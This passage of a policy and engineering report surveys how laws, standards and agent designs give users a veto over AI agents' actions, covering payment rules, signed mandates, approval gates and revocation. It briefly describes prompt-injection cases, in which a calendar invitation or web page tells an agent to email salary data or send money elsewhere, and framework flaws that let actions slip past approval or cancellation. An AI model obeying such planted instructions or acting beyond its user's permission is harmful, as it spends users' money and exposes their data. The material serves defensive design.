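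This definition would also be a good test for an approval request, since a traveller who sees only a total price has the authority to refuse it but little information to analyse. California doesn't require agent developers to meet this test, but the definition is more precise than the phrase "meaningful human involvement" in British law.

### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, but Governor Jared Polis signed a narrower replacement on 14 May 2026, weeks before the original was due to take effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026). The new law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by Elon Musk's company x.AI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

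Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers decisions about a person in education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, healthcare and essential government services. It applies when the technology's output affects the outcome and is more than a minor factor. Unlike in California, human involvement doesn't automatically exempt a decision. The deployer must tell people beforehand that it uses the technology and, if the result is adverse, explain the technology's role within 30 days. The person can then correct inaccurate data and ask for human review, although the deployer has to provide that review only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

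The reviewer must be trained, consider the primary evidence, have the authority to override the decision, and "not default to the system output". The last condition is useful because it addresses reviewers who have the power to disagree but never do. As in the EU's AI Act, however, the deployer chooses the reviewer.

Booking a flight isn't on the list, and Colorado's law expressly excludes routine scheduling, search and product recommendations. It also excludes many fraud-prevention activities, so if the card issuer's fraud model blocks the payment for the Shanghai trip, the law may not help the traveller challenge the block.

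The law doesn't mention AI agents, so it is unclear how it treats general-purpose products. It exempts technology that converses with consumers to provide information, recommendations or other content, as long as nobody markets it for consequential decisions and its usage policy prohibits that use. The exemption clearly suits a chatbot, but it may not cover an agent that sorts a small firm's job applications and sends the rejections, because that agent does more than generate content.

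Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, and the law creates no new right for individuals to sue. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation first, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time employee, so Colorado is unlikely to bring many cases.

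### Federal standards for agents

The US federal government has no binding general rule that requires agents to get their users' approval, but it has begun to address agents by name in technical standards and voluntary guidance. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched a programme for agents in February 2026. NIST says in *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* that it will support industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agents' security and identity.

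The work most relevant to users is a draft by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. It considers how a system can distinguish an agent from the person it acts for, how that person can delegate limited authority, and how to connect an agent's actions to a human's approval in a log that nobody can alter. A shop that could tell the agent from the person could, for instance, let an agent fill a basket but accept payment only from the traveller. But the proposed project focuses on agents within companies, where their actions are easier to see and control, and leaves agents that individuals use for possible later work.

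The draft drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the summary of a November conference talk by Galluzzo (2026), *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NCCoE was still inviting comments that month on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", which some federal documents now use in place of "AI".) A finished guide would be voluntary, though companies could write its requirements into their contracts.

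NIST has also warned against relying too much on approval requests. Its August 2026 blog post *Back to the Future* compares them to an attack in which criminals send login prompts to a person's phone until the person approves one. Agents that ask too often may cause the same approval fatigue. One suggested remedy is a "flight plan", a set of actions that the user approves together. For the Shanghai trip, the user could approve one booking with a specified airline, price and time, and hear from the agent again only if something changes. The post also notes that consumers often give agents their own passwords, which may leave a business unable to tell the agent from the consumer.

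In October 2026, NIST and two security agencies, NSA and CISA, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which covers agents that take significant actions nobody told them to take. It sets out ten voluntary practices, including monitoring agents and shutting down undesired activity. The guidance is mainly for organisations that train and test very capable agents, so it doesn't give consumers any rights.

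### Singapore's checkpoints

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI is much closer to a product team's list of what an agent may and may not do alone. The government launched it as guidance on 22 January 2026, according to the digital ministry (MDDI) announcement *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). It covers organisations that build their own agents and those that use another company's. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

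Under the framework, organisations should first limit an agent's powers. An agent should have only the tools and data it needs for its task, and no more authority than the person it acts for. It should have its own identity, linked to someone responsible for it, and the organisation should be able to take it offline.

Organisations should then set checkpoints where the agent needs a person's approval. The framework suggests four kinds:

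- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision in a medical or legal matter
- irreversible actions, such as making a payment, sending a message or permanently deleting data
- unusual behaviour, such as opening a database that has nothing to do with the task
- actions for which the user has asked to give approval, such as purchases above a certain amount

Under this list, payment is an "authorised decision" in the terms of China's policy. The Chinese software association's standard is stricter on payments, which agents may not make at all. It is less strict on messages, which an agent may send after displaying a reminder.

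The checkpoint for unusual behaviour is valuable because a list of actions can't catch every bad choice. The framework gives the example of an agent that picks a delivery route twice as long as normal. A similar check could stop a travel-booking agent that picks a flight with two stopovers when a direct one costs the same. The user would then hear about the problem while the flight was still free to change. But this depends on the developer knowing what is normal for that user. Some travellers like early flights, and an agent that queried every six o'clock departure would annoy them.

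The last checkpoint would let users reclassify actions, as under one reading of China's item 6. In Singapore, though, organisations may offer this option, and users can't insist on it.

The framework also warns about automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too much, especially one that has performed well before. Computer Weekly lists this bias and unauthorised actions among the main risks the framework addresses. The framework recommends that approval requests be short and easy to understand, without pages of raw logs. It also recommends that organisations train the people who approve actions to recognise common failures, and regularly check whether their oversight works.

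This advice is in some tension with the list of checkpoints. If every message needs approval, the traveller will have to confirm a routine email to the hotel about a late check-in. After confirming twenty such emails, they may check the payment less carefully. The framework lets each organisation decide which messages matter enough to need approval, which is reasonable for guidance that covers both banks and travel sites.

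The framework also recommends telling users, before they rely on an agent, what it can do, which of their data it can access, what they are responsible for, and whom to contact if it malfunctions. This is much more useful than a notice that they are dealing with AI. Employees who use agents at work should also receive training, partly so that they keep the skills they need to notice mistakes.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

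South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect the day Singapore launched its framework, but unlike the framework, it is binding. A company that offers a product or service based on generative AI must tell users in advance that it runs on AI. Consumer agents such as Muse and Dots are built on generative models, so their developers must give Korean users this notice. The Act also covers conduct abroad that affects users in South Korea and requires large foreign companies to appoint a local representative.

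The notice doesn't have to explain what the agent decides. A traveller could read it once when signing up and never hear about individual choices, such as the flight or the seller. The Act is less demanding here than the European Commission's guidelines, under which agents should identify themselves again at key steps such as authorisation.

The Act's human oversight duty is stronger but applies only to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems that could significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights in certain fields, including healthcare, energy, hiring and loan screening. Transport also counts, but only the running of transport systems, so an agent that books a plane seat wouldn't be covered. A company that provides high-impact AI must have people manage and supervise it. The company must also have plans for managing risk and protecting users, and be able to explain the system's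 results as far as is technically feasible.

An agent that screens job applicants could therefore need human supervision under the Act, while the same model booking a holiday would not. Even then, the provider arranges the supervision, and neither the user nor the applicant gets a right to stop the agent. South Korea's data protection law lets people refuse some fully automated decisions that significantly affect their rights or duties, but like Article 22 of the GDPR, it does little for an agent's own user.

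A company that fails to give the required notice can be fined up to 30 million won, or roughly $20,000. If a company neglects its oversight duties, the Ministry of Science and ICT can order it to correct the problem and fine it for ignoring the order. The ministry promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines, so companies have faced little risk under the Act in 2026. Even after that, the maximum fine is far below the €15 million that a company risks for breaking the EU's notice rule.

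### Who decides, and what happens if they ignore the rule?

The rules differ most in who can stop an automated decision and in what a company risks by ignoring them.

| Rule | Who decides which actions need approval? | Who holds the override? | Is it binding? | What happens on breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UETA | The law doesn't require approval | Nobody, though individuals can undo some errors | Yes, in states that have enacted it | A court decides whether the contract stands |
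| California's regulations | The business decides whether to involve a person | The person affected can sometimes opt out; otherwise a reviewer may be able to change the decision | Yes, with compliance due by January 2027 | Fines |
| Colorado's 2026 law | The law doesn't require advance approval | A reviewer chosen by the deployer, after an adverse decision | Yes, from January 2027 unless the court challenge delays it | Action by the attorney general, usually after 60 days to fix the problem |
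| NIST's work on agents | The organisation using the agent | The organisation and its staff | No | No penalty |
| Singapore's framework | The organisation, which may let users add their own limits | People chosen by the organisation, who may include the user | No | No penalty from the framework, but other laws still apply |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | The provider, for high-impact AI only | Supervisors arranged by the provider | Yes | Fines of up to 30 million won, after the grace period |

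Only Singapore's framework suggests that users set some of the boundaries themselves, and it isn't binding. A plausible reason is that job applicants can't choose which software an employer uses, so legislators have to protect them, whereas people who dislike how an agent handles payments can switch to another, which gives developers a commercial reason to offer better controls.

That reasoning works only if people can compare agents before they choose one. None of these binding rules requires a developer to publish a list of the actions its agent takes without asking. A traveller choosing between two agents might discover only after a purchase that one of them buys non-refundable tickets without asking. South Korea could probably fix this most easily, because its notice duty already covers consumer agents and would only need to require more detail.

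## When may an agent spend money without asking?

The answer depends largely on where the user's bank is. In the European Union, a person who pays online normally has to approve the exact amount and the payee, so an agent can make only some payments without asking. American law doesn't generally require approval for each purchase, but a user who gives an agent access to a bank account usually bears the loss if the agent overspends. In China, payment companies have agreed to notify their industry association before they launch agents that pay by themselves.

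These rules are much more exact than the three classes in China's May 2026 policy, because banks were dealing with stolen cards and disputed debits long before agents existed. However, they mainly help establish who is paying, how much and to whom, and do less to establish whether the purchase is the one the user wanted.

### China's convention on agent payments

The Payment & Clearing Association of China issued its 智能体支付应用自律公约 ("Self-discipline convention on agent payment applications") on 24 August 2026, effective the same day. The association drafted it under the guidance of the central bank, the People's Bank of China. Caixin Global's *China Pioneers 'Know Your Agent' Rules for AI Payments* (2026) describes it as the country's first industry guidelines for payments by agents. The convention applies to association members that offer such payments, including banks, payment companies and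 clearing institutions.

People's Daily reports that the convention defines an agent payment as one the agent makes with the user's authorisation and according to the user's genuine intent. These conditions are separate because an agent can stay within its authorisation and still buy something the user didn't mean to buy.

The best-known idea in the self-regulatory convention on agent payments is "know your agent", modelled on banks' "know your customer" checks. According to Zhang (2026), in *严防越权支付行为，探索建立KYA机制！智能体支付应用自律公约正式出台*, members should explore sorting agents into high, medium and low risk, and should check where an agent's model comes from, how it identifies itself, what it may do, which interfaces it calls and how it behaves. In September, Ant International, Mastercard and Visa began work on a shared framework for such checks, although each network would keep its own verification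 and decisions (Business Wire's *Ant International, Mastercard and Visa Initiate Collaboration on Know-Your-Agent Interoperability* (2026)). These checks could keep a malicious agent away from the user's money, but an agent that passes them can still make a poor purchase, such as a bad flight.

Members must also sign an agreement with the user that sets the limits of the agent's authority, and strictly verify the user's identity and willingness to pay. It is less clear how often they have to verify that willingness. The association describes three stages of agent payment:

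- The agent assists, and the user confirms the payment.
- The agent pays by itself under conditions set in advance.
- The agent pays by itself under general conditions.

The second and third stages make sense only if one confirmation can cover later payments. Alipay already offers something like the second stage on Taobao, where the user verifies their identity once and the AI buys a chosen item when its price falls far enough (The Paypers, *Alipay AI Pay launches delegated purchasing on Taobao*). Members should notify the association, test the service, and prepare human support and a rollback mechanism before launching either kind of autonomous payment. Xinhua reported in late August that most agent payments worldwide were still at the first stage.

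The convention tells members to use transaction limits to stop agents from overspending, but Zhang's account gives no figure. Members can set limits in different ways. For example, WeChat Pay introduced an "AI card" in June that holds money separately, so the agent can't reach the rest of the user's funds.

Binding rules contain specific spending limits, although regulators wrote them for human payers. The People's Bank of China issued measures on online payments in 2015 that limit how much a customer can spend per day from a payment account balance, such as money held in Alipay. The limit is 1,000 yuan if the company verifies payments with fewer than two factors, and 5,000 yuan if it uses two or more. The measures set no fixed limit if those factors include a digital certificate or electronic signature. The limit therefore depends on how reliably the company verifies the payer's identity,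 not on what the payer buys.

The convention is self-regulation, and Xinhua describes its approach as "flexible" (柔性). The association can't fine a member as a regulator could. Still, most members need a licence from a financial regulator, and the central bank helped to shape the convention, so members have more reason to comply than the signatories of a general technology pact. Unlike item 6 of the May policy, the authorisation agreement also lets users complain of a breach of contract, for example if a payment company promises that the agent won't spend more than 5,000 yuan and then lets it spend 7,000.

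Disputes about the agent's judgement are harder to resolve. Lu Lei, a deputy governor of the central bank, said in August that existing dispute procedures assume a person makes the final decision, and don't fit transactions that an agent starts. The convention makes the payment provider responsible for the security of accounts, funds and information, but that doesn't clearly cover the cost of an unwanted ticket.

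### Approving an exact amount in the European Union

European law comes closest to giving users a veto over each payment. The second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) requires strong customer authentication when a person starts an electronic payment. The bank must check independent factors from at least two of three categories: something only the user knows (such as a password), something only the user has (such as a phone), and something the user is (such as a fingerprint).

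For online payments, the approval must also belong to one specific transaction. This requirement, called dynamic linking, works as follows:

1. The bank shows the payer the amount and the payee.
2. The payer authenticates, which generates a code specific to that amount and that payee.
3. The bank accepts the code only if both still match.
4. If either changes, the code becomes invalid.

If a traveller approves a fare of €590 and the airline raises it to €610 before the payment goes through, dynamic linking requires the traveller to approve the new amount, even if they would have been willing to pay it. The requirement exists mainly to stop criminals from redirecting a payment after the payer has approved it, but it also stops an agent from replacing an approved fare with a more expensive one.

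An agent that pays later is hard to fit into this system because the user gives the instruction before anyone knows the amount or the payee. "Book me a flight for under €600" sets a maximum, but dynamic linking requires an exact sum. The user could approve the final fare, as happens when an agent stops at checkout, but then the agent couldn't buy a cheap seat while the user slept.

The developer could instead let the agent authenticate for the user. An agent that can read text messages might find a one-time code and enter it without involving the user. But the code would then no longer show that the account holder approved the payment. PSD2 also requires users to take reasonable steps to keep their security credentials safe, and a bank could argue that giving an agent a password and phone access breaches that duty.

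Under PSD2's technical standards, banks may skip fresh authentication for online payments of up to €30, within cumulative limits, for payments to a payee on the customer's trusted list, and for repeated payments of the same amount to the same payee. Some low-risk payments of up to €500 can also qualify. An agent could use these exemptions to buy a coffee or renew a subscription, but a long-haul flight will often cost too much. The bank decides whether to apply an exemption, so the user can't insist on one.

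Merchant-initiated transactions are more promising. The user authenticates once to set up an agreement with a merchant, which later collects the money, as hotels do when they charge for a missed stay. This suits an agent that always buys from the same travel company, but not one that searches the whole market before picking a seller.

An agent's purchase also might not qualify, because the merchant has to start the payment without the payer's involvement. If the agent is merely the user's tool, as some lawyers argue, the user is arguably starting the payment when the agent presses "buy". Under the same theory that binds the user to the agent's contract, the user would then also have to authenticate.

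The EU is replacing much of PSD2 with a Payment Services Regulation, on which the Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement in November 2025. The regulation did not yet apply in December 2026. The Commission's 2023 proposal kept dynamic linking and wrote the treatment of merchant-initiated transactions into the law itself, requiring authentication when the payer sets up the agreement but not for each later charge. It also proposed giving these payers the right, which already covers direct debits, to reclaim a payment within eight weeks.

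The proposal had no separate category for AI agents. A developer could build on the rules for merchant-initiated transactions, but would still have to fit the agent into a system where only the payer or the payee can start a payment. The refund right would be useful where it applied, because it doesn't depend on stopping the payment in time. But a refund from the bank doesn't cancel the contract, so an airline could still demand the price of a ticket it had issued.

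### Giving an agent access to an American account

American law puts less emphasis on prior approval and more on who bears the loss. Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, covers debit cards and electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts. A transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer starts it "without actual authority" and the consumer receives no benefit from it. The consumer's loss is usually limited to $50 if they report a lost or stolen card within two business days of learning that it is missing. The loss can rise to $500 if they wait longer, and further if they don't report an unauthorised transfer within 60 days of receiving the bank statement that shows it.

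Consumers lose most of this protection if they gave the other person access. Regulation E excludes transfers by someone to whom the consumer "furnished" an access device (a card, code or other means of reaching the account). The official commentary gives the example of a relative or co-worker who exceeds the authority they were given. The consumer is fully liable for those transfers until they tell the bank that the person may no longer make them.

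This rule is harsh when applied to agents. Suppose a user saves a debit card with an agent and sets a budget of $700, but the agent spends $1,000. If the law treats the developer as the person making the transfer, the user gave that person access. If it treats the agent as a tool, as the Ninth Circuit did under a different statute in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the user made the transfer. Either way, the bank can argue that it owes no refund.

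A user who revokes the agent's permission in its settings may not have met the notice requirement, because this tells the developer but not necessarily the bank. If the agent still has working card details and uses them, the bank could argue that nobody warned it. It is safer to revoke the permission and also notify the bank.

The user has a better case if a criminal takes control of the agent, for example by hiding instructions in a web page that make it send money to the wrong account. The user gave access only to the agent, and Regulation E's commentary treats transfers as unauthorised when someone obtains the access device through fraud. A bank might reply that the agent was using access the user had willingly provided. The regulation doesn't settle this directly because its drafters didn't have such an attack in mind.

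Separate rules cap a credit cardholder's liability for unauthorised use at $50, but they have a similar weakness because they exclude use by anyone with actual, implied or apparent authority. Cardholders can also dispute a charge for goods that the seller didn't deliver as agreed, but an airline that issues the ticket the agent ordered has delivered as agreed.

Regulation E contains a useful model for setting limits. When a company takes regular payments of varying amounts, such as an electricity bill, it must normally give the consumer advance notice of each change. The consumer can choose to receive notice only when the amount falls outside an agreed range. The consumer then gets fewer notices but still learns of a surprising bill in time to stop the payment. This works because the payee and the purpose stay the same, so an unusual amount is a good sign that something is wrong. For a one-off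 purchase such as a flight, the amount is a much weaker sign.

### How a signed mandate works

Several companies have tried to let users give detailed permission in advance. Notes from Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on agentic payments and the emerging regulatory landscape* (2026) list four major standards that appeared within about a year, each for a different layer of the payment process. One is Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which its *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes as an open protocol for agents that pay on behalf of users. According to the documentation, existing systems expect a person to start a payment directly, so they can't verify that an agent has authority to make one, and this leaves liability unclear (AP2).

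AP2 addresses this with mandates, which are digital documents that somebody signs with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and any later change to the document makes the check fail. In the version that Google released in September 2025, the Shanghai booking would go roughly like this:

1. **The user states the goal.** The agent writes down its understanding of the request in an *intent mandate*. This can name the permitted sellers and products, require a refundable purchase and set an expiry time. If the user won't be present later, they sign it on their own device.
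2. **The airline makes an offer.** The agent asks for a fare, and the airline returns a *cart mandate* with the exact ticket and price. The airline signs it first, which commits the airline to those terms.
3. **The user approves the cart, or the agent relies on the earlier permission.** A user who is present sees the offer on a trusted screen and signs it. If the user is absent, the agent can proceed under the signed intent mandate, although the airline may insist that the user come back and confirm.
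4. **The bank receives a *payment mandate*.** This links the payment to the purchase, and tells the card network and the bank that an agent took part and whether the user was present.
5. **The bank decides.** It can approve the payment, refuse it or ask the user for further authentication.

The airline sees the order and, if the user is absent, the advance mandate that authorises it. It doesn't need to see the user's whole conversation with the agent. *MinMandate* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points out that whoever checks an advance mandate can still learn what task the user is trying to complete, and proposes a way of authorising payments that hides the task. The mandate can also reveal the user's budget, and an airline that reads "up to 5,000 yuan" has little reason to offer a fare of 3,900.

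Afterwards, the signed documents can serve as evidence of which terms the user's device signed, what the airline offered and what the bank received. They are stronger evidence than an activity log that the developer wrote alone, because several parties hold matching signatures and none can edit them unnoticed. The Chinese convention similarly calls for members to explore a tamper-proof chain of evidence covering the user's authorisation, the model's decision, the payment instruction and the risk checks. Including the model's decision is useful because the three AP2 mandates record what the agent was allowed to buy and what it bought, but not why it chose that ticket.

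A signature can't show that the user read the document or that the agent understood the request. A mandate is also useful only if the seller and the bank accept its format. Xinhua counts more than ten agent payment protocols from card networks, payment companies and technology firms in the past year. China's central bank wants unified rules and standards partly to prevent such fragmentation, according to Caixin Global's *AI Agent Payment Risks Catch PBOC's Eye* (2026).

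### A 4,900-yuan ticket on the wrong date

For the Shanghai trip, the user could set a cap of 5,000 yuan or ask to approve the final fare. The cap is more convenient because the agent can buy a good fare before it disappears. The user also knows the most they can lose, provided the cap covers the whole trip. If it covers each payment separately, an agent that accidentally books twice could spend nearly 10,000 yuan without exceeding it. The cap also gives the agent no reason to choose a cheaper flight.

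Approving the final fare lets the user catch these problems, but they have to be available and attentive. The fare may also rise before they respond.

Suppose the user wants to fly on Tuesday the 15th, but the agent buys a non-refundable ticket for Tuesday the 22nd, at 4,900 yuan. The airline is genuine, the agent used the right card and the price is under the cap, so a spending limit doesn't prevent the mistake. The user has lost almost the entire budget on a flight they can't use.

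| Safeguard | What it checks | Would it stop the purchase? |
|---|---|---|
| Cap of 5,000 yuan | The amount | No |
| "Know your agent" | The agent's identity and risk | No, since the agent is legitimate |
| EU authentication | The payer, amount and payee | Only if the page also shows the date and the user notices it |
| Regulation E | Whether someone had authority to make the transfer | No, and the user probably can't get a refund from the bank |
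| Mandate signed in advance | The conditions in the mandate | Only if it includes the date and someone compares it with the ticket |
| Approval of the exact cart | The ticket itself | Yes, if the cart shows the date and the user notices it |

In Europe, dynamic linking requires the bank to show the amount and the payee, so a page showing only "€600, airline" can meet the requirement without showing that the flight is on the 22nd. The user would authenticate properly and approve the wrong flight. Most airlines show the date on their checkout page, but if the agent handles that page, the bank's screen may be the only one the user sees.

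An advance mandate's value as evidence depends largely on its wording. If it gives the date as "Tuesday the 15th", it shows that the agent broke its instructions, and software could have rejected the ticket before payment. If it gives the date as "next week", the user and the developer may disagree about what that meant, especially if the user gave the instruction on a Sunday. If the agent misheard the request and wrote "the 22nd", a user who signed the mandate without reading it has created good evidence against themselves.

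The Chinese convention's definition refers to genuine intent, which gives the user the best argument that the payment went wrong and not just the booking. The user could say that they authorised spending up to 5,000 yuan but never intended to buy this ticket. The payment company could reply that it verified the user's identity, followed the agreement and had no way of knowing which Tuesday the user meant. That reply is fairly convincing unless the company had received the date and could have compared it with the order.

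A better rule for this trip would let the agent buy a refundable ticket for the 15th within the cap without asking, but require it to show the user any non-refundable ticket first. AP2's original design has a setting for refundable purchases but no separate field for a travel date, so the date would have to go in the written description of the request. The drawback is that a refundable ticket may exceed the cap. If it costs 5,600 yuan, for example, the agent has to go back to the user anyway.

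## How can a veto be built into a task of many steps?

A developer can build a veto over a single payment by making the agent stop and ask the user. A task of ten or twenty steps needs several controls: limits that the agent can't exceed, approval requests for the few steps that matter most, and a way to withdraw permission from work already under way. All of these exist, at least as prototypes, but they don't reliably catch harm that builds up from many individually harmless steps, and they can't recall information once it has reached someone else.

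### Why is a chain harder to veto than one action?

Small steps can add up to a result the user would have refused. A user might accept a fare of 3,600 yuan, then 400 for baggage, 500 for a better seat and 700 for insurance, without noticing that the trip now costs 5,200 yuan. Information adds up too. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that combines a person's calendar, location, email and contacts, and infers relationships that no single source disclosed.

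The plan may also change after the user has approved it. If the direct flights to Shanghai sell out during the search, the agent may switch to a connection through another city. An approval for the direct flight doesn't cover the connection, and an approval broad enough to cover it would also cover many flights the user doesn't want.

Agents can also pass work to other agents. The user's agent might ask a travel agent to find a flight, and the travel agent might then ask a payment agent to pay for it. Each may receive only a summary of the task, which can omit a condition such as "refundable only". If it does, the payment agent may have valid card details and a valid instruction to buy a nonrefundable ticket.

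The irreversible steps also don't always come last. A booking site may ask for the traveller's ID number before it shows the final price. The user can then refuse to pay, but the site already has the number.

### Sorting actions by what they can damage

Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources on how agents get permission to act, and recommend matching the control to the risk. An agent can do low-risk reading under a narrow permission if its actions are logged. For medium-risk operations, the service the agent contacts should check each call. Payments, deletions, external messages and changes to permissions should need the user's approval. Under China's May 2026 policy, most reading would be an autonomous decision and most payments would be authorised decisions.

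*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) instead sorts actions into five classes by reversibility. The classes could apply to the Shanghai trip as follows.

| Class | Suggested policy | Example from the trip |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Act without asking | Compare fares |
| Restorable | Act, then tell the user | Add a private calendar entry |
| Compensable at a known cost | Ask, or use a budget approved earlier | Buy a ticket with a fixed cancellation fee |
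| Hard to recover | Ask every time | Buy a ticket that the airline refunds only at its discretion |
| Irreversible | Never act without explicit authorisation | Send an ID number to a booking site |

This gives developers a consistent basis for choosing which steps to ask the user about, but the choice depends on how they classify each action. Waghmare and Sufi drafted ratings for 536 tools. When one of them reviewed a sample with AI help, only 75 of the 148 new ratings matched the drafts, and most of the others were stricter. Two developers could therefore classify the same actions in good faith and still let their users veto quite different steps.

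A reversible action can still be harmful. Many users would object to an agent reading three years of their calendar entries, even though this may fall in the "no effect" class because it changes nothing outside the agent. A classification for banks in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) partly addresses this by considering consequences as well as reversibility. It treats drafting an email as fully reversible and contacting a customer as hard to reverse, and it puts creating further agents in a separate class because this increases what the first agent can do.

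### Can the agent check itself?

An agent's own judgement is a weak safeguard. In tests reported in *SEAM* (2026), researchers paused agents just before they confirmed a form and asked them whether to submit it or stop. The question reduced harmful confirmations by 5 to 12 percentage points. It worked better when the decisive fact was on the page in front of the agent, and had almost no effect when the agent had read that fact in an email several steps earlier.

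Surapani and colleagues therefore want a check outside the model. The model proposes a tool call, and separate software decides whether the user's permission covers it. In their example, a user asks a calendar assistant to summarise the week's meetings, and one invitation contains a sentence telling the agent to email salary information to an outside address. If the permission covers only reading the calendar, the check blocks both the salary lookup and the email, without having to recognise that the sentence is malicious.

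If every call goes through such a check, a call outside the user's permission can't run, whatever led the model to attempt it. Choosing where to put the check is difficult. Software close to the model has access to the user's task, but another agent may call a tool by a route that avoids that software. A check at the airline is much harder to avoid, but the airline may know only that the card is valid and a seat is available. Surapani and colleagues recommend using several checks together, since no single location has both access to the whole task and control over every route a call can take.

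### An approval request doesn't always pause the task

Many developers build agents with ready-made frameworks that include an approval function. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six of these frameworks and found a serious flaw in all five that can ask for approval before an action. If the agent starts two actions at the same time and only one needs approval, the other can go ahead while the user is deciding. For example, an agent might request approval for a flight while booking an airport car, and a user who rejects the flight could still have to pay for the car.

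In 1,200 test runs with real models, an action went ahead during the pause 215 times. That rate probably overstates the problem for everyday tasks, because models working on more natural customer-service tasks made their changes one at a time. Khan also built a gate outside the frameworks that holds every action until the user has decided. The gate blocked all the violations in the tests and added only about a millisecond to each change, so delay is not a good reason to leave it out. It works only if every action has to pass through it.

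Even a proper pause doesn't help if the approved action changes afterwards. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examined 17 security advisories for three agent products. In 12 of them, the approval didn't cover what the agent did. In the other five, the approval remained valid after the facts behind it had changed, such as when someone rewrote a script the user had already approved.

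The remedy is to check the permission again when the action takes effect. If the user approves a refundable ticket and the airline then changes the terms, the booking should fail until the user approves the new ones. Santos-Grueiro shows that services can do this reliably if they combine the check and the action in one operation, so that the permission can't change in between. But the service must know which facts the approval depended on. An airline can check the fare and the refund terms, but not whether the user still has a meeting in Shanghai.

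### Narrow permissions and helper agents

A narrow permission, such as Huxiu's example of a flight budget that expires on Friday, gives the outside check exact limits to enforce. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends that the permission also list the steps that need approval.

Expiry limits the damage from a permission that the user has forgotten. But permissions usually expire at a set time, even if the agent finishes the task earlier. If the agent buys the ticket on Monday and the permission lasts until Friday, the agent might buy another in between. Limiting the permission to one purchase would prevent this.

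Huxiu's essay on action permissions proposes that when one agent delegates to another, the second agent's authority should never exceed the first's. *AGENTCAP* (2026) describes a way to enforce this with signed permissions. Each agent can pass on only a narrower version of the permissions it holds, and the system treats a request for more as invalid. Before an action, the system checks every link in the chain of delegation and refuses the action if anyone has revoked one.

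A record of the chain isn't enough to give the user a veto. *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that existing login standards can record who acted for whom without reducing anyone's powers along the way. A user could then learn which helper bought the wrong ticket, but the system wouldn't have stopped the purchase.

The rule about helpers has the same gap as a spending cap that applies to each payment separately. If an agent with a 5,000-yuan budget gives two helpers 5,000 yuan each, they can spend 10,000 yuan together unless all payments count against one shared limit. A shared limit is fairly easy to set for money, but private information has no obvious unit to count. Surapani and colleagues found no mechanism that limits how much information an agent may combine from different sources for a given task, and they consider this the least developed part of the field.

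Somebody also has to turn the user's plain-language instructions into limits. If the model does this badly, the outside check will enforce the wrong limits, so the user needs to see them before they take effect.

### What happens when the user presses stop?

Revocation should stop an agent from using a permission even after a task has begun, but a stop button may end only part of the work. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a task that has queued a message and made a reservation with another company. When the user cancels, the system withdraws the agent's credentials and the program closes, but a remote worker can still pick up the message and complete the reservation.

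Their solution has several steps:

1. The system ends the original permission, so nobody can issue new permissions under it.
2. Each service that could still act installs a block against work that depends on the old permission.
3. The services account for messages already on their way to each other.
4. The system reports that the work has stopped, that it hasn't, or that it can't tell.

The last answer is useful because an interface that shows "cancelled" when the outcome is unknown may lead the user to book another flight and pay twice. In Zhu and Wang's small set of scripted tests, a scheduled action still went through after cancelling alone, and after ending the permission without blocking the services. Adding the block stopped it. But the method needs cooperation from every service involved, and it doesn't reverse anything that happened before the block.

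Current products often offer weaker guarantees. *Airlock* (2026) compares the controls in several agent frameworks and finds that stopping work in progress mostly depends on the software cooperating. Under A2A, a protocol for passing tasks between agents, an agent attempts to cancel a task when asked, "but success is not guaranteed". *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes a case in which the user stops a task but an approval request stays on the screen, and pressing "allow" later still runs the step. A proper stop would withdraw all open requests.

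Users also need to know what the agent had already done when they stopped it. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026) studied public reports of problems with coding agents and recommends that interfaces separate completed actions from cancelled ones. If the user stopped the Shanghai trip task partway, they would know to contact the airline if they saw "Ticket bought, calendar entry not added" rather than just "Task stopped".

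### Delay and reversal

A delay gives the user time to stop an action without requiring them to approve it. In one of Huxiu's example rules, an agent that tries to delete more than 100 files has to wait five minutes while the system notifies an administrator. An agent could similarly wait ten minutes before buying a ticket. Delays work well for emails and deletions, which can usually wait, but a cheap fare may disappear in that time. A delay protects only users who see the notice in time.

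Rollback is fully reliable only for the agent's own information. *Revisable by Design* (2026) notes that developers can always return this information to an earlier state. Returning it to a point before the agent booked a flight doesn't cancel the ticket.

For actions in the outside world, a developer can prepare a compensating action, which makes up for a step without erasing it. *POLAR* (2026) summarises SagaLLM, a system that prepares these actions when it plans a task and carries them out in reverse order if something fails. On the Shanghai trip, the agent would delete the calendar entry, cancel the ticket and request a refund. The user might still have to pay a cancellation fee.

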